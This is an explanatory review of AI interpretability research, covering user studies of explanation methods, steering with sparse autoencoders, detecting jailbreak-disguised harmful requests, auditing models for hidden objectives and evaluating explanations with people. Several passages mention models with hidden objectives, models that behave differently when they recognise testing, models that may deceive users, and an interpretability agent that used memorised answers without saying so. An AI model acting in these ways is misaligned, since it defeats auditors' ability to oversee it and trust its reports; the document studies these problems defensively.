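| A model trained on data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
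| Some ages had been replaced with 38 | 4 |
| Two properties recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours were divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. People can see that data from 1994 are out of date without an explanation of the model. The last four rows are flaws in the data, and participants noticed only one of those on average. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

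That explanation was faithful, because the model did favour people aged 38, but the participant mistook a fault in the model for a fact about incomes. A faithful explanation helps a developer find a fault only if the developer is willing to doubt the model.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw false charts, in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the properties so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less willing to deploy it. Of all respondents, about two-thirds considered the model ready for use. Data scientists with more experience were somewhat more careful. People read the curves more accurately than SHAP's charts, and false curves made them more sceptical of the model than false SHAP charts did.

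### Flaws that nobody suspects

The jump at 38 was at least visible in the charts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied flaws that an explanation may not show at all. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag that appears in some of the images.

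The researchers deliberately trained models with flaws of this kind. In one case, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a pre-pubertal child. To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they added it to images that the model had placed in other age groups and counted how many moved to the pre-pubertal group. They classed a model as flawed if more than 85 per cent moved. They classed a model as sound only if the figure stayed below 10 per cent for the tag and for the two other signals they used, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

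They then tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution marks the pixels that mattered. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. For each, the researchers made three comparisons:

| What they compared | What a close match would mean |
|---|---|
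| The flawed model's explanation of a tagged image, and the correct explanation, which names only the tag | The method can confirm a flaw that the engineer suspects |
| The flawed and the sound model's explanations of ordinary images | The engineer is unlikely to notice an unknown flaw |
| The flawed and the sound model's explanations of tagged images | The engineer may suspect a sound model |

When the researchers knew what to look for, feature attribution and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective at detecting the blur. None of the methods could reliably reveal the flaw when the signal was unknown. Feature attribution also raised false alarms about sound models.

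The explanations missed flaws because they lacked generality. An explanation of the model's output on an X-ray without a tag can be perfectly faithful and still not show what the model does with tags. Similarly, an auditor who read only the bank's letters to applicants outside postcode 4417 would never learn that the bank refuses everyone inside it. The false alarms are a problem of faithfulness, because those explanations point to something the model ignores.

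Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible misleading signals. Participants who weren't warned could not detect the flaw with any of the explanations. Only concept activation helped those who were warned, and only if the signal was visible.

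The researchers recommend that people who suspect a model relies on a particular signal generate explanations for images that contain it. This is sound advice, but someone who can add a tag to an image can also just check whether the prediction changes, which requires no explanation. The researchers used that test to establish which of their models were flawed.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the result. It proposes a measure that works for all types of explanation and concludes that some may reveal unknown flaws. Even if a method scores well, an engineer who hasn't been warned of a flaw might not notice what the method reveals.

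### Steering a model

Developers also want to change what a model does. One way is steering, which means altering the model's activations while it runs, for instance by adding the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature. If researchers have correctly identified the feature for a concept, adding its direction should make the model express that concept.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with ordinary methods on two small Google language models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts from published descriptions of features. The model had to follow an everyday instruction while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

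3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the instruction gets zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 1.5.

One of the simplest steering methods is the difference in means. It needs some texts that contain the concept and some that don't:

*w* = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

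Suppose two neurons have average activations of 3 and 1 on texts about the bridge, and 1 and 1 on other texts. Then *w* is (2, 0), and adding a positive multiple of it raises only the first neuron's activation. We can also detect the concept in a new text by taking the inner product of *w* with the text's activations.

Wu and colleagues tested detection separately. A score of 1 means that texts containing the concept always rank above texts without it, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. These are averages over both models:

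| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Feature chosen by its published description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

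Asking the model to include the concept (prompting) worked best for steering and requires no knowledge of the model's internals. The new method, ReFT-r1, came closest to prompting among the methods that change activations directly.

The last two rows suggest two reasons why the features did badly. Choosing features with labelled examples greatly improved detection, so many of the published descriptions must have been poor guides to what their features detect. Wu and colleagues say that automatically written descriptions tend to concern individual words and miss more abstract ideas. The descriptions therefore failed partly on faithfulness and partly on abstraction. But steering didn't improve with detection, because the descriptions were incomplete for that purpose. As with single neurons, what activates a feature doesn't show what it does to the output.

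Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this comparison underrated sparse autoencoders. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, the features performed almost as well as LoRA on the same benchmark. This shows that the original descriptions caused much of the earlier poor performance. Features still aren't the best choice for a developer, because prompting had scored well above LoRA. Supervision also removes some of the appeal of sparse autoencoders, which is that they find concepts without labelled examples.

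Features have beaten other methods in some narrower tasks. Wu and colleagues mention a project that used features to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for search patterns, in its code. Regular expressions are a simple concept with an obvious form, so a short description of them can be accurate and cover nearly everything that matters.

### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for a practical task on which sparse autoencoders should have had an advantage. The team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

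They compared features with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of all the activations in one layer, using weights learned from labelled examples. The probe can use anything that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the training data, including incidental wording. The researchers expected a detector that used only a few features to be less likely to rely on such wording, and therefore to work better on new kinds of prompt.

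To test this, they trained the detectors with some jailbreaks and tested them with others. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The results contradicted their expectation:

| Detector | Training data | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One feature | Poor | Much worse than the probe |
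| About 20 features | Good | Clearly worse than the probe |

Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the sparse autoencoder's rebuilt activations also did worse on new kinds of prompt. This points to a lack of completeness, since the rebuilt activations seem to have lost information that mattered for the task.

The features did help the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless prompts came from data sets with different formatting, such as brackets at the end. A detector could have learned to recognise this formatting instead of harm, so the researchers removed the differences. To find the problem, a person only had to recognise what one feature responded to and see that it was unrelated to harm. The correction probably also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understated how useful the features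 were.

Even this success may not have required features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which also studied detection, found that simple methods could identify misleading patterns and poor data about as well as features did. The researchers say in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative for comparison.

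Smith and colleagues reduced their work on improving sparse autoencoders after these and other disappointing results. They still considered the autoencoders useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, but no longer expected them to transform the field.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputes what the detection test shows, arguing that even a sparse autoencoder that separated all of a model's concepts perfectly might not produce a better detector. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding to decide which features the detector may rely on. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a small gap would have been acceptable but a large one suggests that the features miss the right concepts.

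Marks gives the example of a classifier that relied on gender when it read people's biographies. He and his colleagues identified the features related to gender and removed them, without needing labelled data that separated gender from everything else. This worked because the features were abstract enough for a person to recognise as gender, and faithful enough for their removal to be effective. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that this made the task easier than it had seemed, though he thinks the approach could still help where no such shortcut exists.

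### Searching a model for hidden objectives

An auditor may not know what kind of fault to look for. In 2025, Marks and his colleagues studied this situation with an auditing game in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Features can suggest where to look, but Marks reports that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, also worked well in the game. He concludes that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and that interpretability as a whole is therefore less necessary.

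Access limits what an auditor can try. Searching the training data requires a copy of it, and examining features requires the model's weights and activations. Orgad and colleagues point out that safety worries often concern the most powerful models, whose owners tend to keep the weights private. An outside auditor who can only send questions to such a model can use neither method.

An incomplete explanation can be enough to find a hidden objective in a model, because an auditor can follow up a single faithful clue with other tests. Completeness becomes important when the search finds nothing, since the auditor then has to decide whether the objective is absent or is in a part of the model that the explanation leaves out.

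*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what an auditor might learn from inside a model but not from a single output. A program translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor. "El doctor" is a correct translation, so it doesn't show whether the program chose the masculine form because of the profession.

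Suppose an auditor finds a neuron that causes a translation model to use the masculine form and activates on sentences about doctors. If all the doctors in the examples are men, the neuron might be responding to men, which wouldn't suggest bias, just as the detector for harmful requests might have responded to rudeness. The auditor needs to test it on sentences about men who aren't doctors and women who are. An explanation that passes this test could reveal bias in a single translation. Without such an explanation, the auditor would have to look for a pattern across many.

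An explanation that holds for one kind of data may not hold for another. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests. Researchers had found it in chat data, but it did not generalise to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues want explanations used in evaluation to be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict what a model will do.

Companies can examine the internals of their own models. Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a 2025 safety audit of its model Claude as a concrete use of interpretability with demonstrated value. Anthropic has also studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This matters to auditors because a model with this ability may behave differently in normal use. According to a summary of Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, simple steering was more effective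 in that work than complex methods. Such steering requires a faithful direction for one concept, but not an explanation of the rest of the model.

### What should researchers aim for?

These results have led researchers to disagree about how to judge interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, wants to judge it by progress on practical tasks that stand in for real safety problems. The main argument for this approach, from Smith and colleagues, is that a method that will one day help with very hard problems should already make something new possible. Researchers can also measure success objectively when they can describe the task without mentioning interpretability.

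Nanda's approach depends on choosing the right tasks. Marks thinks researchers have often chosen ones where interpretability had little chance of being especially useful, so failures on those tasks are weak evidence against interpretability. Success on a practice task also may not carry over to the real one. Still, the approach guards against wishful thinking better than letting researchers decide for themselves whether they have understood a model.

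Others, including Leo Gao, defend the older goal of fully understanding models. Full understanding matters most to an auditor who needs evidence that a model has no dangerous mechanism. Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions.

Smith and colleagues reply that there may be no true set of concepts inside a model for researchers to find, and that a decent approximation could be enough to investigate failures or detect deception. Marks goes further, arguing that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. These replies are convincing for people who want to find or repair a fault, but less so for someone who has to certify that a model has none, because an approximation may omit the part that matters.

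Marks also thinks that only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated. He expects more value from cases where developers know what problem they are worried about but lack the data to isolate it. For example, a model might give the answer it represents as correct or the one it predicts a person will consider correct, and the two may nearly always be the same. One person replying to Marks questions whether such cases will arise in practice, since developers could put the same effort into creating better data.

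David Bau defends research driven by curiosity because nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues give some examples that support him. In one, researchers studying the insides of language models described induction heads, parts that help a model learn from examples in its prompt. This work later influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of language model. The original research might have looked unimportant if judged only by its immediate uses.

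Orgad and colleagues don't want to stop such work, but they do want researchers to keep track of what it makes possible. They call interpretability research actionable if its findings lead people to take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, for some purpose outside interpretability. They rate it on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action, and validation is how well they have shown that it works. For the bank's loan model, the ratings might look like this:

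| What researchers report | Concreteness | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| "This neuron may be relevant to fairness." | Low | Low |
| "Set this neuron to zero to stop the refusals based on postcode." | High | Low |
| The same instruction, with a test in which the 40 applicants get their loans and no other decision changes | High | High |

Orgad and colleagues also insist on comparing interpretability methods with other approaches, such as prompting and fine-tuning. They object to "grading on a curve", in which researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another. The bank's developer could, for instance, enter the same postcode for every applicant instead of changing the neuron. If that worked just as well, the explanation would have added nothing to the repair, even if it was completely faithful. A developer who wanted to know why the model had learned the rule might still value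 the explanation.

This demand is reasonable for any method that researchers offer as a tool, and AxBench and the DeepMind experiments show how much it can change the conclusion about a method. It is a poor way to judge early work, such as the work on induction heads, because there was nothing yet to compare it with. Some researchers also object to counting every practical benefit as a success. They regard safety as the only proper aim and worry that methods for improving performance could make dangerous systems more capable. Orgad and colleagues prefer a standard that includes both safety and performance.

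A successful action doesn't prove that the explanation behind it was right. Setting the neuron to zero might stop the postcode refusals by disrupting all of the model's processing of addresses. Orgad and colleagues therefore ask researchers to check that a change has the predicted effect and leaves unrelated behaviour intact.

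## Can an explanation be fitted to the person who asks?

A developer can use the finding that a certain neuron causes a model's mistakes, but a doctor usually can't. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a January 2026 research agenda by Barez, proposes a system that would do the technical work and answer the doctor in medical terms. The doctor could then ask it in ordinary language to correct the model.

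A language model could explain the same finding differently to a doctor, a patient and an auditor, whereas a layered explanation offers everyone the same texts. But the language model can also write a fluent account of something that never happened inside the system it is explaining, in terms the reader finds convincing.

### From a question to a tested answer

In Barez's main example, a general practitioner (GP) asks a medical AI whether a 72-year-old patient should have surgery. The AI advises against surgery, although the patient has strong vital signs and a localised condition, and the GP asks why.

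Two other programs help to answer. The investigator is a language model trained to answer questions about the medical model's activations. The agent is a language model that turns the GP's request into technical steps and chooses the tools for each one. The process has six main stages:

1. **Propose hypotheses.** Age may have counted against surgery directly, or it may have raised the model's estimate of risk. The model may instead have drawn on what it learned about elderly patients' outcomes, or combined several factors.
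2. **Locate the mechanism.** The agent looks for the parts of the network that made this recommendation depend on age. It disables them or patches their activations to check that they affect the result.
3. **Test the hypotheses.** A neuron that activates for this patient might represent age or risk. The agent tries a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few. If the neuron activates only for the young patient, it probably represents risk.
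4. **Explain.** The agent reports the result in medical language.
5. **Correct.** If the GP finds a fault, the agent changes the model.
6. **Verify.** The agent checks that the change worked and did no other damage.

Two further stages monitor the corrected model for invented facts and check whether a clever prompt or more training can bring the fault back.

The third stage affects patients' safety. If the neuron represents risk and the agent disables it to remove an age bias, the model also loses its ability to recognise genuine risks.

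In Barez's sample explanation, the patient's age was a primary factor and raised the perceived risk of surgery, while the strong vital signs counted for less. A GP can judge whether this makes sense for the patient without knowing what a neuron is. Barez would judge such explanations by how many of the model's errors they help experts catch and how rarely they lead experts to reject correct recommendations.

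### Correcting the model

Suppose the GP replies that the model gives age too much weight. The agent could suppress the neurons for age, weaken the link between age and risk, or train the model on cases where age shouldn't determine the answer. It would try several methods on test cases and recommend the one that fixes the fault with the least damage. Because age is sometimes a good reason to avoid surgery, the agent may have to ask the GP how much weight age should have.

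After the GP approves the change, the agent tests the model on other patients and on general medical questions. It also checks whether the model has started using the date of birth in place of age.

One of the proposed checks is circular. In another version of the example, the GP asks the system to remove the influence of hair colour. The system adjusts the medical model's weights until the investigator answers "No" when asked whether hair colour influences the decision. It then asks the investigator the same question to confirm that the correction worked. But the adjustment might only have stopped the investigator from detecting the influence. A better check is to change only the hair colour in patients' records and see whether the recommendations change. Barez's plan to test the model's behaviour on varied patients could include this check.

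Corrections would also be permanent and apply to all later patients, so a doctor's mistake would be more serious. In one of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and is out of breath after a long flight. The model diagnoses a lung infection, and the proposed system steers it towards jet lag as the more probable explanation. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. A model corrected towards jet lag could be more dangerous than it was before. Barez acknowledges that experts can disagree or be biased, and that separate corrections may interact badly. A hospital would therefore need other doctors to review each correction before it took effect.

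### What exists already?

Barez calls the plan "a proposed research agenda, not a finished system". Many of its parts exist, including tools for tracing circuits, steering models and editing their weights. Researchers have also built several programs that answer questions about activations:

| Program | How it works |
|---|---|
| LatentQA (2024) | Researchers give a model prompts with known properties, such as an instruction to answer as Harry Potter. They train a second model to answer questions about those properties from the first model's activations. |
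| Activation Oracles (2025) | The same approach with about a million training examples and a wider range of questions |
| Predictive Concept Decoders (2025) | The second model sees only 16 concepts extracted from the activations, so people can trace its answers back to them. |

An investigator of this kind is most reliable for properties like those in its training examples. If those examples never involved hair colour, its answer about hair colour deserves less trust.

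The missing part is a system that connects these tools to an expert's judgement. Barez proposes testing one on models with planted faults. Experts would look for the faults using the system's explanations, the model's own explanations or no explanations. Until someone runs such a study, there is no evidence that the system would help the GP make better decisions.

### Reading internal states as words

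Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a way to read activations without training a second language model. Their method, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is called the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that a set of activations makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. It has three steps:

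1. For 1,000 texts, calculate how a small change in the activations of layer *ℓ* would change those of the final layer, at the same position and at later ones.
2. Average these effects into a single table of numbers, *J*ℓ. Averaging removes effects that occur only in a particular text.
3. For a new text with activations *h*, calculate a score for every word in the vocabulary:

scores = softmax(*W* norm(*J*ℓ *h*))

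*W* is the model's own table for turning its final activations into word scores, "norm" rescales the activations, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it counted to five. The highest-scoring words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model read fabricated search results, the highest-scoring words included "fake" and "injection", though its answer didn't necessarily mention the problem. An auditor could use such words as clues.

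A list of words is easy to read, but it doesn't explain a decision. If "elderly" and "risk" appeared for the surgery patient, the GP still wouldn't know whether they had influenced the recommendation, or in which direction. Researchers have to change the activations to find out.

A correct word in a readout can still mislead the reader. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, but when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The word "Spanish" in the readout therefore helps to explain the model's answer to the question but not its choice of language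 when writing.

Gurnee and colleagues themselves call the lens an imperfect tool. The representations it finds account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer's activations, so they leave out most of what the network represents. The basic method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network.

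### A model that teaches its user

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue for "agentic interpretability" in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. In this approach, a language model explains itself in conversation with the user, works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and adapts its explanations accordingly. The aim is for the user to learn how the model behaves.

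A patient who asks about the surgery recommendation might not know what "localised" means. The model could explain the term and then prompt the patient to guess what it would recommend for someone younger. A wrong guess would show what to explain next.

Kim and colleagues offer only hypothetical examples, and they accept that conversation is a poor way to find everything that matters in a model, especially one that might deceive the user. They suggest that researchers could question such a model while changing its internal parts, because it would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see. An auditor would still need methods that don't depend on the model's cooperation.

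Conversations are also hard to compare. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the result depends on which questions a user happens to ask, so it is hard to reproduce or trace to a cause. Two patients could ask about the same recommendation and come away with different ideas of how the model works. Kim and colleagues propose ending each conversation with a written summary. The summary can be as wrong as the conversation, but it gives other people fixed statements to check.

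### New words for unfamiliar concepts

Even a cooperative model may lack suitable words for an explanation. Familiar terms can mislead, as when the skin-cancer model used "plaque" and "scale" but apparently didn't reason like a dermatologist. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for concepts that people and models don't share. A new word reminds people that the model's concept may differ from theirs. To be useful, the word must be general enough to use often but specific enough to be informative.

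One method adds a word to the model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it. The training data contain prompts with the new word, each paired with a preferred and a rejected response. The rest of the network stays the same, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

Hewitt and colleagues created a word for "diverse" and tested it on Google's Gemma model by asking it to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma usually chose 5 or 7. It had only about a 20 per cent chance of naming a randomly chosen target within 100 guesses, while random guessing would have a 69 per cent chance within ten. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

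To learn one of the model's own concepts, researchers had the language model Gemma rate its own responses, then trained a new word for "good" on the best and worst of them. When they used the new word to ask for an "extremely good" response, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for an "extremely not good" one, the average was 3.2. Gemma answered one of these negative requests by refusing to give a tiramisu recipe. People can learn something about Gemma's standards from this, since refusals were often among its lowest-rated responses.

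These experiments show that a model can use new words, but not that people can. Learning a word also takes effort, as participants found when they had to apply new concepts to imaginary aliens.

Researchers can at least check a definition of the new word. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) uses a method called plug-in evaluation. Researchers ask the model to describe the word, replace the word with this description in a prompt, and measure how far the model's behaviour stays the same. This can expose a description that the model has made up, but even a description that preserves the behaviour may mean something else to a human reader.

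### Can a language model explain itself?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that asking a chatbot to explain its answer only produces more text of the same kind. The explanation comes from another run of the model, and it can't describe the activations, weights or training data that produced the answer if that run has no access to them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in the same prompt doesn't solve this. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

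He gives the example of lawyers in New York who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and could be found in legal databases.

Sarkar would let chatbots keep producing such texts, since arguments for and against an answer can help people think, but he wants a chatbot to state first that it can't explain its own behaviour. He also notes that many people don't need to know how the model works. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and can test an explanation of it in the spreadsheet.

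Later evidence supports the warning but suggests that the title overstates it. In the language experiment, changing a model's internal state changed its report, which showed that some reports depend on internal states. Barez also cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which models trained to explain their own computations did so better than other models did. But Dehaene and colleagues mention earlier work in which a language model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it got the result. Whether a model can explain itself therefore depends on what it is explaining, so researchers have to test each kind of explanation separately.

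One test requires no access to the network. Chen and colleagues, who called it counterfactual simulatability, used it on language models' explanations in 2023. A person reads the model's explanation of one answer and predicts the model's answers to related questions. If the medical model's explanation for advising against surgery is that the patient is 72, a reader would expect different advice for an otherwise identical patient aged 50. If the advice stays the same, the explanation has misled the reader.

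An explanation such as "I considered all relevant factors" would rarely fail this test because it predicts almost nothing, so researchers also need to measure how many questions an explanation helps people answer. The test also compares only outputs, so an explanation can pass it while describing the wrong internal steps.

### Can an agent do the research?

Barez's system relies on an agent that can design experiments and interpret the results. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built such an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) and gave it six circuits that human researchers had already explained. One was the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. The agent used its tools about 14 times for each part of a circuit to try to work out what that part did. Another language model, GPT-5, then judged whether the agent's explanations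 matched the published ones.

The agent's explanations often matched, but overall it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one step.

Matching the published explanations was weak evidence of good research. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the Mary circuit, it listed the parts and their functions from memory, although it had never mentioned recognising the task during the experiments. To test whether the agent used its evidence, the researchers mixed scrambled results with the experimental ones. Its accuracy hardly changed at first, but fell substantially once scrambled data exceeded 70 per cent of the mixture. The agent therefore relied partly on evidence, though memory may have helped when the evidence was poor.

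The published explanations weren't always right either. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word, but in 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that noticed this and disagreed with the researchers would lose marks.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model's output. They used this to score how well an explanation groups heads by function. For the Mary circuit in GPT-2 small, random groups scored −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and the experts' groups scored 0.21. The check tests only the grouping, so an agent could put the right heads together and still describe their function wrongly.

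An agent explaining a new medical model would have no published circuit to recall, but it could draw on a lot of medical knowledge. It could give the GP a sensible reason to avoid surgery at 72 even if it had learned nothing from the model's activations. The better a language model's knowledge of the reader's field, the harder it may be for the reader to notice an invented explanation.

### Checking the translation

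An explanation translated into everyday or medical language can leave out neurons and layers. But it must preserve whether a factor caused the result or was merely present, which way it pushed the result, roughly how much it mattered, and which cases the finding covers.

Suppose the medical model gives a 30 per cent probability to recommending surgery for the 72-year-old. Changing only the age to 50 raises this to 70 per cent. If the age stays at 72 but the feature for risk gets the activation it would have at 50, the probability rises to 60 per cent. The agent might write several sentences about this for the GP:

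| Sentence | Does it follow from the tests? |
|---|---|
| "The patient's age made the model less likely to recommend surgery." | Yes |
| "Most of this effect came from the model's estimate of risk." | Yes, if other tests have shown that the feature represents risk, since it accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points |
| "Age counted for more than the patient's strong vital signs." | No, because nobody has changed the vital signs |
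| "The model is biased against older patients." | No, because the tests involved one patient, and age can be a legitimate medical reason |

Barez's sample explanation includes a claim like the third one. A GP would probably find it as believable as the others, so the system has to keep track of the evidence for each sentence. It could store the finding behind each sentence and a result that would prove the sentence wrong. If no result could prove it wrong, the sentence is too vague. If nobody has looked for such a result, the agent should run the test or remove the sentence.

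This doesn't reveal what the sentences omit, for example that the hospital's name also affected the recommendation. The system therefore also has to check whether omitting any of the findings could change the reader's decision.

Someone who hasn't seen the findings should then read the sentences and predict the results of new tests, such as the recommendation for the same patient at age 60. This adapts plug-in evaluation to check the behaviour a reader expects. A language model could make many such predictions cheaply, but it might get them right from its medical knowledge alone, so researchers would have to compare its predictions with and without the explanation.

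The same test can show whether versions for different people agree. The GP might read about perceived surgical risk, while the patient reads, "The system linked your age with a higher chance of complications." Both should answer "surgery" when asked what the model would probably recommend for an otherwise identical patient aged 50.

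## How can usefulness to non-experts be tested?

Researchers often call an explanation useful without testing it on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that mentioned tests, interviews or feedback involving people. The researchers read those papers, set aside 16 that were off topic, and found that 128 had tested an explanation method on people, or 0.7 per cent of the whole collection.

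The true figure is probably higher, because the team searched for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback" but not for "user study", a common name for this kind of test. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences. According to the model's answers, only 11 per cent included user studies.

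Many of the existing tests are also weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on only two or three experts. Many researchers recruited students to evaluate explanations meant for people such as pilots or doctors. Others simply asked participants whether a method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors.

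Human tests are slow and expensive, and lack of knowledge is another obstacle. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, 44 per cent said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim divided tests of explanations into three levels, according to how much they involve people. A letter explaining why a bank refused a loan could go through all three:

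| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field, doing the real task | Debt advisers use the letter to advise clients |
| Human-grounded | Lay people, doing a simplified task | Online workers read the letter and predict the bank's decision about another applicant |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the words in the letter |

The "experts" at the top level don't have to be experts in machine learning, and most debt advisers are not. Tests at the bottom level are the cheapest and most common. Of the 617 papers in the survey, 56 per cent claimed to measure faithfulness, about five times as many as included user studies.

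Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a way to connect the levels, which they call task-grounded objective evaluation. Researchers would choose a specific human task, test explanations on it with people, and check whether an automatic measure predicts how well those people do. They would substitute the measure for tests with people only if it does. The claim that a property such as stability or brevity makes an explanation useful is then a hypothesis about one task, which an experiment can refute.

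Take the bank that refuses everyone from one postcode. Suppose that 70 of its 1,000 applicants live there, 40 of whom meet the income rule. Researchers want to know whether they can judge explanations by the share of decisions they predict correctly, so they give three explanations to three groups of auditors and count how many auditors discover the postcode rule:

| Explanation | Decisions predicted correctly | Auditors who discover the rule |
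|---|---|---|
| "Income minus debt must be at least 20." | 96% | 5% |
| "We refuse everyone from postcode 4417 and accept everyone else." | 63% | 90% |
| "Income minus debt must be at least 20, and we refuse everyone from postcode 4417." | 100% | 90% |

The auditors' percentages are invented, but they show how a measure can fail. The least accurate explanation is as good as the most accurate one for this task, so the automatic measure is a poor substitute for testing auditors. It might still work for debt advisers who have to predict which clients will get a loan, but researchers would have to check that separately.

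Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that validated measures can't fully replace tests with people. A measure may also become less reliable once researchers design explanations to score well on it, because the new explanations can differ from those used to validate it.

### When a simplified task gives the wrong answer

Tests of explanations can mislead even when they involve people. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments and a study in which participants thought aloud. The studies examined two common shortcuts. One is to use a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the real task, such as predicting the AI's decision from its explanation. The other is to ask people how much they trust or prefer an explanation.

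Buçinca and colleagues found that results on the proxy tasks did not predict results on real decisions, and that people's ratings did not predict how well they performed on those decisions. In lecture slides that discuss the study, Krishna describes the real task as judging whether food contains more than 30 per cent fat, with a yes-or-no answer from an AI.

An explanation can help people predict an AI's answer without helping them notice when the answer is wrong. Suppose the AI explains that a meal is high in fat because it contains avocado. Anyone who reads this can predict the AI's answer. But if the green slices are cucumber, a person has to look at the meal to notice the mistake, and the explanation may have persuaded them that they don't need to. People also have to study the explanation in a prediction task, but they often skip it when making a real decision.

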